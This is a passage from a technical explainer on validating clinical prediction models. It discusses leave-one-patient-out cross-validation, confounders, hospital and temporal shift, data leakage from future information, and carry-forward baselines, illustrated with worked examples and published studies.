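If $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.8, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 0.2 and the patient has ten past records, the error is 0.22 for the known patient and 1.0 for the new one. The LOPO estimate would be 1.0 or slightly more, over four times the error of 0.22 in actual use.

The premise concerns the model's training data, not its inputs. A model may use a new patient's measurements from earlier in the same stay, as in the brain haemorrhage study above. LOPO still correctly estimates performance on new patients, because they will supply such measurements too.

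Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) generalized this reasoning in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*. Cross-validation is unbiased if the training data have the same joint distribution with the held-out data as with the future data, so that the training set is as informative about the held-out records as it will be about the future ones. The records need not be independent. Even a record-wise split meets this criterion if the model will predict further records from the same patients, at times drawn at random from the same period.

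Forecasting does not meet that condition, because the records to be predicted all come later. Saeb and colleagues make the same point in their reply. If the aim is to detect whether a known patient is developing a disease, a record-wise split lets the model use later information about that patient's condition.

Rabinowicz and Rosset also offer an alternative to holding out whole patients, a correction that converts a record-wise score into an estimate for new ones. In a record-wise split, the prediction for a record is correlated with its outcome through the patient's other records, which makes the squared error too small. The corrected score adds the missing part back:

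$$\text{CV}_c = \text{CV} + \frac{2}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\mathrm{Cov}(y)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of records, and $H$ is the table of weights that each prediction gives to the outcomes of the other records. $\mathrm{Cov}(y)$ contains the covariances between outcomes, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ sums the products of matching weights and covariances. The correction works for linear models and squared error, and the analyst has to estimate the covariances. LOPO works with any model and doesn't require that estimate. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for classification and deep learning.

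### The 2017 dispute over holding out people

Little attributes three claims to Saeb and colleagues and disputes each: that holding out people imitates clinical use, that doing so correctly estimates the error on new people, and that record-wise splits understate this error because they make the training and test sets dependent.

Little models the data as a mixture, in which each record comes from picking a person at random and then drawing the measurements from that person's own distribution. The records are independent and identically distributed under this model, although they form clusters, one for each person. A random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, but a split by person does not, because the test set contains one cluster and the training set contains the others. Little concludes that holding out people breaks the assumption of identical distributions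 on which cross-validation depends, and that the result is not a consistent estimate of the error on new data.

Little supports the model with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the measurement he examined, each person's values differed significantly from the training values when that person was held out. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. He takes this as evidence that the records are independent in practice.

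The facts are compatible with the opposite conclusion. Whether two records from one person are independent depends on whether that person is treated as fixed. In the simulation model of the previous section, each measurement includes a fingerprint $b\,u_{ik}$ and daily variation $c\,v_{ijk}$. For a given person the fingerprint is constant, so successive records are uncorrelated, as Little observed. Across people drawn from a population with the same diagnosis, the fingerprint is random, and two records of one person have covariance $b^2$. This covariance cannot be detected from correlation over time within a person. A large $b$ would produce the large differences between people that Little reports.

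A new patient in the clinic, like a held-out patient, has a distribution that the training set doesn't contain, so a test that removed this mismatch would be too easy. The assumption of identical distribution applies to whole patients, and it holds if the study recruited them at random from the population. Little's mixture model suits models that will be used on new records from the same people.

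Little also argues that holding out people causes underfitting. If the pattern linking measurements to disease is partly specific to one person, holding that person out removes part of the pattern from the training data, and no model could predict well. He offers this as another explanation for the higher errors that Saeb and colleagues found with patient-wise splits.

Little of this is a fault of the method. Suppose one patient in 20 has a subtype of the disease that the model can recognise only if its training set includes an example. The probability that a random group of 19 patients includes at least one is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. For the final model, trained on 20 patients, it is 64%. The final model will therefore be almost as poor at recognising the subtype in use as the LOPO models are in testing. Only the difference of two percentage points is a bias of LOPO, which is slightly pessimistic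 because each of its models trains on one patient fewer.

Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021) make the underfitting argument in an applied study, *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*. They predicted the survival of 24 irradiated minipigs from 72 blood samples, three per animal. Their best model with fewer than 100 genes was about 95% accurate when they held out whole animals, and record-wise accuracy was as high or higher throughout. They attribute the gap to overfitting in the record-wise analysis and underfitting in the animal-wise one, and say the animal-wise figure is biased downwards. Each test set held six samples, the equivalent of two animals, so the models were trained on 22 animals instead of 24. That difference might justify a small upward adjustment, but it is no reason to think that the true accuracy lies halfway between the two figures.

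Saeb and colleagues reply that for diagnosis the choice is obvious, since the model is trained on people whose condition is known and applied to people whose condition is not. They write that with a record-wise split in a small study, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. They say their claim about new people requires the study to recruit its subjects at random from the target population. They concede that one can construct cases in which record-wise splits are unbiased despite differences between people, for example if the model cannot learn those differences, but say they have never met such a case in biomedical data.

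Saeb and colleagues make the stronger case about diagnosis in new patients, but several of Little's points still hold. Dependence between records does not in itself make a split wrong, as Rabinowicz and Rosset's criterion later confirmed, though the same criterion supports matching the split to the intended use, which Little was reluctant to adopt as a rule. Little is also right that the choice of split does not change the model. A model that has learned to recognise people is equally useless whichever split is used to test it. He advises running both splits and looking for the cause of any discrepancy.

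### Confounders that patients share

Little's strongest example is a fault that LOPO cannot reveal. Suppose all the healthy people in a study are younger than the people with the disease. Ageing affects voice, gait and many other measurements, so the model can separate the groups by age alone. Age is a confounder here, a variable related to both the measurements and the diagnosis. Holding out one person at a time does not remove the problem, because the link between age and diagnosis is the same in everyone else.

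For example, suppose a study includes ten healthy people aged 20 to 40 and ten patients aged 60 to 80, and uses a voice measurement that depends only on age. In every fold, the model learns to classify anyone whose voice indicates an age above about 50 as diseased. It classifies every held-out person correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. In a memory clinic where everybody is over 60 and half have the disease, the same model would classify everyone as diseased, and its accuracy would be 50%.

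The LOPO score of 100% is correct for a population in which the sick are old and the healthy are young. The model fails because the clinic serves a different population, which breaks the second of the three premises. A shared confounder differs from identity leakage, where the score is wrong even for the population the study sampled. Little's worry that researchers will trust a confounded result because it came from the recommended kind of split is valid for LOPO scores in general.

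To detect a confounder, the analyst has to measure it and use it in the test. Varoquaux describes a study that estimated people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so the model's predictions might have reflected movement. The team therefore also tested the model on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated, and it still predicted age.

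Varoquaux adds that it is better to balance the test data than the training data. A model trained only on people who moved by a certain amount would have fewer examples to learn from and would work only on scans with that amount of movement. In the voice example, the equivalent test is to compare patients with healthy people of the same age. If the groups don't overlap in age, this test would require recruiting more people.

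### When the model moves to another hospital

All patients in a single-hospital study share that hospital's equipment, staff, referral patterns and diagnostic habits. To see what this does to the score, add a hospital effect $h$ with variance $\sigma_h^2$ to the simple model used above for known patients. Within one hospital, $h$ is the same for everyone, so the model absorbs it into the average. Given enough patients, the expected squared error on a new one from the same hospital is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and LOPO estimates this correctly. At another hospital, it is

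$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 2\sigma_h^2$$

because the model carries over the old hospital's effect and lacks the new one's. Data from one hospital contain no information about $\sigma_h^2$, however many patients the study includes.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured the loss on real data. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five sources: three in China, one in the United States and one mainly in Germany. The task was to assign up to 17 labels, such as atrial fibrillation, to each recording. They used two neural networks (a ResNet and a transformer), logistic regression and XGBoost, and averaged the AUC over the labels.

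They first trained each model on one source, estimated its AUC by 5-fold cross-validation within that source, and then tested it on the other four. The cross-validation estimate was too high in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and training source. The average overstatement was about 0.055, and the largest was 0.134, for the transformer trained on the largest Chinese source. The overstatement was much smaller for models trained on the American source, from −0.008 to 0.040, so it depends heavily on the training source.

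These folds were random and not grouped by patient, so identity leakage could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain much. In the source from Shandong Provincial Hospital, 96% of patients had only one recording, and the overstatement was still between 0.071 and 0.085.

Leinonen and colleagues then trained on four sources together and tested on the fifth, rotating which source they held out. They estimated the AUC in advance, once with random folds that mixed the four training sources and once with folds that each held out one of those four. The table shows how much, on average, each estimate exceeded the AUC on the fifth source.

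| Model | Random folds | One source held out per fold |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.0005 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.004 |

Adding more hospitals to the training data did not correct the estimates from random folds, because each test fold still came from hospitals that the model had already seen. Holding out whole sources removed nearly all of the average error. With only five sources, however, individual estimates could still be far off. The ResNet's estimates typically missed by 0.137 with whole sources held out, compared with 0.159 for random folds.

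The sources were easy to tell apart. A ResNet identified the source of a recording from the signal, age and sex with 97% accuracy, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source. Predicting the source from the diagnoses alone was 63% accurate. Any study with data from several hospitals can run this check, which resembles the previous section's tests for identity leakage but identifies hospitals instead of people.

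The result fits with other work. Leinonen and colleagues cite a sleep apnoea study in which results on an external test set differed drastically from those of 10-fold cross-validation. They also cite a 2013 theoretical paper showing that holding out whole sources gives an unbiased estimate of performance on a new source. Baygin and colleagues also argue in their 2026 tutorial that data from several centres cannot support a claim about a new centre unless the analyst holds out whole centres.

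These limits are not a reason to avoid LOPO for a model that will be used only where it was built. Leinonen and colleagues consider random folds suitable when several hospitals develop a model for their own use. Holding out hospitals can also underestimate the final model's performance when only two or three hospitals supply data, because leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

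### Matching the split to the use

Hornung and colleagues give a rule that covers all these cases. The test data in each fold should resemble the data the model will be used on, and the training data should resemble the full dataset used to build the final model. The table applies the rule to four uses. When a use combines several of these, such as new patients at a new hospital in a later year, the test data have to come from patients and hospitals that are absent from the training data, and from a later year.

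| What will be new in use | Example | Split that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A record from a known patient, at a random time in the same period | Filling in a day on which staff took no measurements | Record-wise |
| A later period for known patients | Predicting next week's treatment changes for patients in the training data | Train on earlier records, test on later ones |
| A patient from the same hospital | Diagnosing someone on their first visit | LOPO or patient-wise k-fold |
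| A hospital | Using the model where none of the training data came from | Hold out one hospital at a time, with all its patients |

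## Temporal leakage: using information from after the moment of prediction

LOPO splits the data by patient, without regard to time. In the hospital study, an input for a test patient's day 5 can therefore depend on something that happened on day 12, and the 19 patients used for training may include some who arrived a year after the test patient.

The prediction time is the moment when a model in use would have to give its output. Temporal leakage occurs when training or test inputs contain information that did not exist, or was not available, at that moment. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, count a measurement as a leak if the model has it at a given time in training but the hospital's computer system would not yet hold it at that time. Later information can also enter through the choice of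 records or training patients, and LOPO does not prevent it.

### Inputs built from the patient's own future

Suppose a ward measures heart rate once an hour for four hours, and a model has to predict each hour whether the patient's heart rate will later go above 100. Patient A's values are 70, 72, 74 and 110, and patient B's are 70, 72, 74 and 76. Their readings are identical for the first three hours, so during that time no model could distinguish the two patients using heart rate alone.

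Resting heart rate differs from person to person, so an analyst might subtract each patient's own mean to make patients comparable. The mean over the whole stay is 81.5 for patient A and 73 for patient B. The table shows the results of subtracting this mean and of subtracting only the mean of the values so far.

| Hour | A | B | A minus whole-stay mean | B minus whole-stay mean | A minus mean so far | B minus mean so far |
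|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | −11.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 | −9.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 74 | 74 | −7.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 110 | 76 | 28.5 | 3 | 28.5 | 3 |

After subtracting the whole-stay mean, the first value is −11.5 for A and −3 for B, so the first hour's adjusted value already contains information about A's later rise. A's last value is 34 higher than B's, which raises A's mean by 34/4 = 8.5 and lowers A's earlier adjusted values by the same amount. In general, if a patient's last $r$ of $m$ values rise by $\Delta$, subtracting the mean lowers each earlier value by a further $r\Delta/m$.

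LOPO does not detect the problem. If a study had ten patients like A and ten like B, every training set would contain both kinds, so the model would learn a cut-off of about −7 for the first hour and classify every held-out patient correctly. On the ward, a patient has only one measurement by the end of the first hour, so the mean equals that measurement and the adjusted value is 0 for everyone. The model would then predict that nobody's heart rate will rise, and it would be right for half the patients.

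Several other routine calculations have the same effect:

- Interpolation fills a gap using the values on both sides. If a blood result is 1.0 at 6 a.m. and 4.0 at 6 p.m., the interpolated value at noon is 2.5, which reveals at noon that the result is going up.
- A centred window averages measurements from before and after each record. A five-day centred average for day 10 includes days 11 and 12. If the task is to predict a treatment change on day 11, the average includes the patient's response to it.
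- Whole-stay summaries, such as the highest temperature, the number of blood tests or the length of the stay, give every record the same value, and staff know that value only when the patient leaves.

Diagnostic codes are a common example in hospital data, because hospitals assign them mainly for billing and finalise them after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well these codes alone "predict" whether a patient will die in hospital. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 intensive-care and emergency patients. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. Without vital signs, blood results or medications, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. Published models that used much more of the same patients'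 records had performed less well.

The most influential codes explain the high scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113, and one for palliative care by 98. Other leaks are harder to spot. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest this is because clinicians take the time to document such a minor problem when a patient is otherwise stable.

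Ramadan and colleagues split the data so that no patient had admissions in both the training and test sets. The codes still leaked information, as they would under LOPO, because the information came from the test patient's own record. The study does not measure how many points of AUC the leak added, because it has no comparison model restricted to early information. They also found that, of 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data, 92 predicted something about the current admission, and 37 of those 92 used that admission's codes as inputs despite a warning in the database's documentation.

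Scores depend more on late information for some outcomes than for others. In *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)*, a model predicting death in hospital had an AUC of 0.91 on past records and 0.89 when it ran live at discharge, but only 0.77 when it ran live at "Door + 4", early in the stay. For readmission within 30 days, the corresponding figures were 0.71, 0.71 and 0.69. It would be an error to quote 0.91 for a tool meant for newly arrived patients, although the fall from 0.89 to 0.77 is not itself an error, because predicting death soon after arrival is harder.

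*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that excluding information from after the moment of prediction does not prevent all leakage. Some inputs available at that moment still reveal the answer. For example, doctors who have started antibiotics because they suspect sepsis learn nothing new from a sepsis alarm that relies on those antibiotics.

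Testing on later patients does not remove leaks from inputs either, because if the inputs contain the outcome in both the earlier and later data, the score will be high in both. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, argued that a model predicting new cases of high blood pressure had such a leak, although its developers had validated it on data from the following year.

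### Training on patients treated later than the test patient

Even when every input was available at the moment of prediction, LOPO trains on patients who came after the one it tests. Suppose the hospital study recruited its 20 patients over two years, and the hospital switched after the tenth to blood-oxygen sensors that read three points lower. When patient 11 arrived, no model could have been trained on readings from the new sensors. LOPO tests patient 11 with a model trained on the ten earlier patients and the nine later ones, so the score is a poor measure of how much the switch would have worsened the model's predictions. The same problem arises with a new drug, guideline or virus variant.

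Unlike a leaking input, this may or may not be a problem, depending on what the LOPO score is meant to estimate. The score is a fair estimate of the model's performance on a new patient from the same two years. But the hospital will use the final model on later patients, and if conditions keep changing, those patients will differ from the study's patients much as patients at another hospital would.

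A simple case shows how much LOPO can miss. Let the outcome be a number that rises by $\delta$ from each patient to the next, and let the model predict the average of its training patients. Leaving out all other sources of error, the mean squared error is

$$\text{LOPO: } \frac{n^2(n+1)}{12(n-1)}\,\delta^2 \qquad\qquad \text{next patient: } \frac{(n+1)^2}{4}\,\delta^2$$

With 20 patients, the LOPO error is $36.8\,\delta^2$ and the error on patient 21 is $110.3\,\delta^2$, three times as large. Most held-out patients have both earlier and later patients in the training set, and the differences in the two directions partly cancel. All the training patients for patient 21 are earlier, so this cancellation doesn't occur.

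Changes over time were especially fast during the COVID-19 pandemic. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, used routine blood tests from a hospital in Linz, Austria, to predict whether a patient would test positive for the virus. They trained six kinds of model and kept each patient in a single set. They split the 2020 patients at random in one version, and in another they trained on data up to October 2020 and tested on November and December. The best AUC fell from 0.917 with the random split to 0.814 with the split by date, and all six models lost between 0.10 and 0.13.

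They also predicted which of the infected patients would die. The best AUC for this task fell only from 0.881 to 0.857. AUC fell by between 0.02 and 0.05 for five of the six models and rose slightly for the other.

Part of the larger drop may come from having fewer positive cases to train on. Cases rose steeply at the end of 2020, so the random split left about 620 positive cases for training, while the split by time left about 230. That reduction alone would probably make a model worse, so the drop is closer to an upper limit on the effect of time than a measurement of it.

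Dates can also inflate a score in the same data in another way. Roland and colleagues added blood tests from 2019 to enlarge the training set, all of them negative because the virus had not yet reached Austria. When the random test set also included 2019 patients, the best AUC was 0.965 instead of 0.917. Anything in a blood test that correlates with the year helps a model recognise those negatives, but it is no use for a patient who arrives during the pandemic.

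Not every model deteriorates. In *Deep Learning for Daily Monitoring of Parkinson's Disease Outside the Clinic*, Atri, Urban and colleagues (2022) combined LOPO with a test on later data. Seven people with Parkinson's disease and four without it wore a smartwatch for up to 23 hours a day. A neural network classified five-second stretches of movement that resembled walking. In each fold, they trained the network on ten people's first ten days of data, then tested it on the eleventh person's data from the same period and from one, two and three months later.

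| Group | Accuracy, first ten days | Accuracy, one to three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Without Parkinson's | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| With Parkinson's | 88.7% | 90.2% |

The result is reassuring about changes within a person over three months. It does not test for changes over calendar time, because Atri and colleagues counted days from each person's own start, so some training data may have come from after the test period. With eleven people, it is also hard to know what stayed stable. Six of the seven patients were men and three of the four others were women, so a network that had partly learned to tell men from women would be just as stable.

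Ali, Guidetti and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger drop, but from a different comparison. In *Real-world chronic recordings from implantable adaptive deep brain stimulation systems*, they used signals from electrodes in the brains of 13 people with Parkinson's to classify each ten-minute record as a period of good movement, poor movement or sleep. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the three classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 was 93.1% when they split the 20,723 records at random and 39.2% when they held out one recording day at a time. With shuffled labels, it was 33%.

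The random split left near-copies of the test records in the training set. Patients filled in a diary every 30 minutes, so three successive records usually shared one diary entry and label. With 80% of records in the training set, there is a 96% chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) that it includes at least one of the two other records that share a test record's diary entry. One of the inputs also came from 15-minute windows, which were longer than the records themselves.

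The 39.2% may somewhat understate performance. Scores for individual days ranged from 0% to 92.6%, and some days contained no examples of one of the classes. If a day has no periods of poor movement and the model predicts even one, F1 for that class is 0 and the average over three classes cannot exceed about 67%.

LOPO would have removed the near-copies. The 54-point drop therefore reflects a problem with random splits, and a LOPO score is unlikely to be wrong by nearly that much. Neither of Ali and colleagues' tests held out whole patients, so the training set still included the patient's other days.

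### Choosing records by their distance from a known outcome

Researchers often align patients by the event they want to predict. To build a model that warns of a heart attack six months ahead, they take each patient's record from six months before the attack and compare it with records from people who had none. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, point out that nobody can select records this way once the model is in use, because a doctor who sees a patient today does not know whether that patient will have a heart attack in six months, in three years or never.

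They demonstrated the effect with childbirth, chosen because its timing is well understood. From insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 of similar age and address who did not give birth that year. They then chose one month of claims per woman in two ways:

- For the aligned records, they used the month that lay three months before the birth, or before a matched date for women who did not give birth.
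- For the calendar records, they used January for everyone.

In the aligned records, every woman who went on to give birth was about six months pregnant, and her claims contained many signs of pregnancy. In January, however, a woman who would give birth that December was not yet pregnant.

Models trained and tested on aligned records had the highest AUC. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same models on the January records, performance fell sharply, and most of the new errors were missed births. The models gave women due in October, November or December a very low probability of birth because they had learned to predict no birth when a record showed no signs of pregnancy. Models trained and tested on January records performed in between, about as well as could be expected when many of the pregnancies had not begun.

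A better algorithm does not help. The neural network outperformed logistic regression on the aligned records but did worse on the January ones. LOPO does not help either, because the analyst selects the held-out woman's record by the same rule as the training records.

The distortion also affects research on risk factors. Yuan and colleagues re-examined a study that had measured a blood protein in people who had just had a heart attack. They simulated the association between the protein and heart attacks if the researchers had instead measured the protein at random times before the attack. When they assumed that the protein rises gradually, the association was between 17% and 64% of the published size. The distortion does not affect inputs that never change, such as genes.

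Leakage is less obvious when the outcome determines where a patient's records end. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common design for predicting sepsis, in which records run from admission to onset for patients with sepsis and to discharge for the others. If sepsis usually begins within three days, almost every record from day 6 onwards belongs to a patient who never had it. A model can then do well by using the time since admission, or signs of approaching discharge such as coming off a ventilator. In a LOPO analysis, the held-out patients' records end by the same rule, so the model can use the same cues to predict their outcomes.

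Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, measured how this kind of selection changes a model's score. They predicted death within a year of admission to a New York hospital, counting a move to hospice care as death. Their "backwards" design started from each patient's death, or last visit if the patient survived, and kept the one admission closest to a year before it. This kept 23,579 of 98,946 admissions. Their "forwards" design started from each admission and looked ahead, which kept 92,148. They trained a random forest on each set and tested each model on a random sample of other patients from the same years, on new patients from 2016, and on 17,868 admissions from 2017 that neither design had filtered.

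| Design | AUC, random patients | AUC, new patients in 2016 | AUC, admissions in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 0.895 | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Forwards | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.883 |

The designs scored almost equally well on the random test. In 2017, the backwards model fell 0.063 short of its random-test score and the forwards model 0.022 short. The backwards model also had less than a quarter of the training data, which may explain part of its lower AUC in 2017. It doesn't explain the gap between that AUC and the random-test score, because the same model produced both. The mix of patients also differed, with about 6% of the backwards training admissions ending in death within a year, compared with 14% of those in 2017.

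### Which of these studies compare with LOPO

Only one of the six studies in the table used LOPO. Two others used random splits that never put the same patient in both the training and test sets, so they are also informative about LOPO. The other three compare something else.

| Study | Less strict test | Stricter test | Comparison with LOPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atri and colleagues | LOPO, first ten days | LOPO, up to three months later | Yes |
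| Roland and colleagues | Random, patient-wise | Later months | No, but close |
| Major and colleagues | Random, patient-wise | Later years | No, but close |
| Ali and colleagues | Random, record-wise | Whole days held out | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Records aligned by outcome | Records from January | No, it compares ways of choosing records |
| Ramadan and colleagues | None | One split by admission date, patients kept apart | No, it compares no splits |

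None of them scored the same model with both ordinary LOPO and LOPO restricted to earlier patients. The patient-wise random splits are a reasonable substitute for ordinary LOPO, because patient-wise 10-fold and LOPO differed by only 0.002 on average in Hagan's simulation.

### How to repair it

The repairs have to happen before and during the split, in this order:

1. Fix the prediction time of every record, for example 8 p.m. each day.
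2. Rebuild each input from what the hospital's system held at that time.
3. Choose which records to include by a rule that staff could have applied at that time.
4. For a test record at time $t$, train only on other patients' records whose outcomes were known by $t$.
5. Leave a gap between training and test periods wherever their windows overlap.

For step 2, the relevant time is when a value entered the system. If a nurse draws blood at 8 a.m. and the laboratory stores the result at 10:30, a prediction made at 9 a.m. cannot use it. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on this storage time alone, because other dates in a record can be misleading. For instance, coders flag some diagnoses as "present on admission" only after the patient is discharged. Ramadan and colleagues also ask authors to publish a short statement of where each kind of input came from and when it became available.

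Avoiding this leakage usually requires only small changes to the calculations. The mean so far replaces the whole-stay mean, the last known value replaces interpolation, and a window that ends at the prediction time replaces a centred one. Atri and colleagues set each person's threshold for detecting movement using only the first day of wear. This threshold uses no future data on later days, but on the first morning it still depends on data from that afternoon.

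To check for temporal leakage, one can delete everything the system stored after a record's prediction time, run the data preparation again and compare the new inputs with the originals. Any input that changes depended on later information. In the heart rate example, A's first value would change from −11.5 to 0. The check imitates real use, in which the hospital's system repeats the same extraction and preparation steps each time it requests a prediction, as Albu and colleagues describe. They accept that some small leaks do little harm, but advise handling times correctly from the start to guard against later problems of any size.

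For step 3, Yuan and colleagues offer three options. The simplest is to use a starting point that anyone can recognise when it arrives, such as a date, a birthday or an admission. The second is to take several windows from each patient, spread over the whole period before the event, and weight them by how common each situation is. The third is to look back a random length of time from each event, as long as the longest look-back plus the window covers the entire change from healthy to ill.

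Step 4 combines a split by patient with a split by time. Let $s_{kl}$ be the calendar time of record $l$ from patient $k$, and let $h$ be how long it takes to learn the outcome. For a test record from patient $i$ at time $t$, the training set is

$$T(i,t) = \{(k,l) : k \neq i \ \text{ and } \ s_{kl} + h \le t\}$$

Ordinary LOPO applies only the condition $k \neq i$. In the hospital study, $h$ is one day, since the outcome is whether treatment changes the next day. For predicting death within a year, $h$ is one year. A model in use in January 2016 could have been trained only on admissions up to January 2015, because nobody yet knew which of the later patients would survive the year. Major and colleagues trained on admissions up to the end of 2015 and tested on 2016, so even their stricter test was slightly too lenient. They note that at least a year would pass between collecting the data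 and using the model.

The waiting time $h$ has to apply to every record, including those whose outcome is known early. If a patient dies after a month, the outcome is known at once, while survival is known only after the full year. If the analyst added each record as soon as its outcome was known, the training records from the past year would all come from patients who died.

In principle, the training set changes with every test record. Using the patient's admission date as $t$ for all of that patient's records reduces the computation to one fit per patient, the same as LOPO. This is slightly strict, because it excludes data from other patients that the hospital would have collected during a long stay.

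The waiting time already separates outcomes from the test period, so step 5 matters mainly when the same patients appear in both the training and test data, as when a model forecasts the later course of known patients. If each input summarises the previous 48 hours, a test record from Wednesday morning shares measurements with a training record from Tuesday morning. The gap then has to be at least the length of the input window plus the time it takes to learn the outcome. When the split also separates patients, training and test inputs cannot share data unless an input describes the whole ward, such as the number of infections there in the past week.

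### What the time limit costs

When a model is trained only on earlier patients, there is little training data for the first patients tested. If the 20 patients in the hospital study came one after another, patient 1 has no earlier patients, patient 2 has one, and patients 2 to 20 have an average of ten, compared with 19 in LOPO. An analyst who requires at least ten training patients can test only the last ten patients.

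A time-ordered test uses smaller training sets, which make its score pessimistic even if nothing changes over time. In the earlier example, where excess error was proportional to $1/n$, LOPO gave an excess error of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 10 for the final model. A time-ordered test on the last ten patients, training on the 10 to 19 patients who came before each one, would give an average of 14.4.

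To separate the effect of smaller training sets from the effect of time, the analyst can run a second test. For each test patient, the analyst counts the earlier patients and draws that many training patients at random from everyone else, regardless of date. If the two scores agree, small training sets explain the loss. If the time-ordered score is clearly worse, something changed over time. The same control would have shown how much of the drop that Roland and colleagues reported came from having fewer positive cases.

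A time-ordered score can also understate a steady trend when the analyst averages it over all patients. In the example where the outcome rises by $\delta$ per patient, the average squared error over patients 2 to 20 is $37.8\,\delta^2$, hardly more than LOPO's $36.8\,\delta^2$, because the early patients' predecessors came only a short time before them. Over the last five patients it is $81.5\,\delta^2$, much closer to the $110.3\,\delta^2$ for the next patient. Reporting the most recent patients separately is therefore useful, although the figure will be rough with so few of them. Recent results also go out of date. When Roland and colleagues used each month's AUC to predict the next month's, the prediction was too high in most months between June and December 2020.

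A time limit on the training data is impractical in some studies. If all 20 patients were in hospital during the same month, few outcomes would be known before most of the test records. Ordinary LOPO with inputs free of later information is then the best available test, and its score applies to conditions in that month. Fixing the inputs and the choice of records excludes no patients, so a small study has no reason to skip either fix.

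### When the dates are not real

Applying the time limit requires knowing the true order of patients, which public datasets often hide to protect privacy. MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a single random amount that differs between patients. Intervals within a patient's record stay correct, so an analyst can still rebuild inputs as they stood at the prediction time, but the order between patients is lost. For example, a patient admitted in 2012 may appear under 2153 and one admitted in 2018 under 2121, so sorting by date would put the later patient first.

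MIMIC-IV gives a three-year range for each patient, such as 2011 to 2013, from which an analyst can work out a range for each admission. A cautious split trains only on admissions whose range ends before the test patient's range begins, which means discarding any that overlap. The version of the diagnostic codes can also help to sort admissions into earlier and later ones, although the codes themselves are unsafe as inputs. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 on October 1, 2015, and *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* treats the ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-IV as belonging to 2008 to 2015 and the ICD-10 codes to 2016 to 2019.

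Ramadan and colleagues split MIMIC-IV by admission date and mention that its dates are shifted, but do not explain how they ordered the admissions. If they sorted by the shifted dates, their test set was not really later than their training set. Their finding about discharge codes doesn't depend on the order of patients, so it would hold either way.

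## Correlated decisions: when a patient's next decision resembles the last

Doctors usually keep a patient on a treatment that is working, so most treatment decisions repeat the one before. Such decisions are correlated, meaning that knowing one makes the next easier to predict. The same is true of states that last, such as low mood or being on a ventilator. A model can therefore score well by predicting that the last decision or state will continue, even if its inputs contain no information from after the prediction time.

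Suppose the model in the hospital study predicts the treatment each patient will receive the next day. Each patient's 30 days include 29 decisions that follow an earlier one, for a total of 580 across the 20 patients. The doctors changed the treatment in 29 of those 580. A carry-forward baseline predicts that each decision will be the same as the last. It is right 551 times out of 580 (95%) but predicts none of the 29 changes.

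LOPO does not remove this effect. Staff know today's treatment when they ask for a prediction about tomorrow, so the held-out patient's earlier decisions are legitimate inputs. A model trained on 19 patients can learn to repeat the last treatment, and that rule works equally well on the twentieth. The 95% correctly estimates how often the model will agree with a new patient's doctors, but it is not evidence that the model can identify when a treatment needs to change. Deleting the previous treatment from the inputs may not help either, because a drug's effects on blood results or blood pressure can reveal which drug the patient is taking.

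### Why accuracy and AUC can hide the problem

A second model might predict a change on 35 of the 580 days. The doctors did change the treatment on 15 of those days, and the model predicts the right new treatment each time, but they kept the same treatment on the other 20. The model is right on 531 unchanged days and 15 changed ones, so its accuracy is 546/580, or 94%. That is lower than the carry-forward baseline, although the model correctly predicts about half the changes and 43% of its predicted changes are correct.

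In general, let $c$ be the share of decisions that are changes, $q$ the share of changes that the model predicts correctly, and $f$ the share of unchanged days on which it wrongly predicts a change. Its accuracy is

$$(1-c)(1-f) + cq$$

The carry-forward baseline has accuracy $1-c$, so the model beats it only if $cq > (1-c)f$. When 5% of decisions are changes, $f$ has to be less than $q/19$, and few models that give useful warnings have an $f$ that low.

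AUC depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Suppose drugs A and B are each given on half the days. If the outcome is "drug A tomorrow", the carry-forward baseline has an AUC of about 0.95. If the outcome is "a change tomorrow", the baseline always predicts no change, so every day gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. Coding the outcome as a change therefore prevents persistence alone from producing a high AUC.

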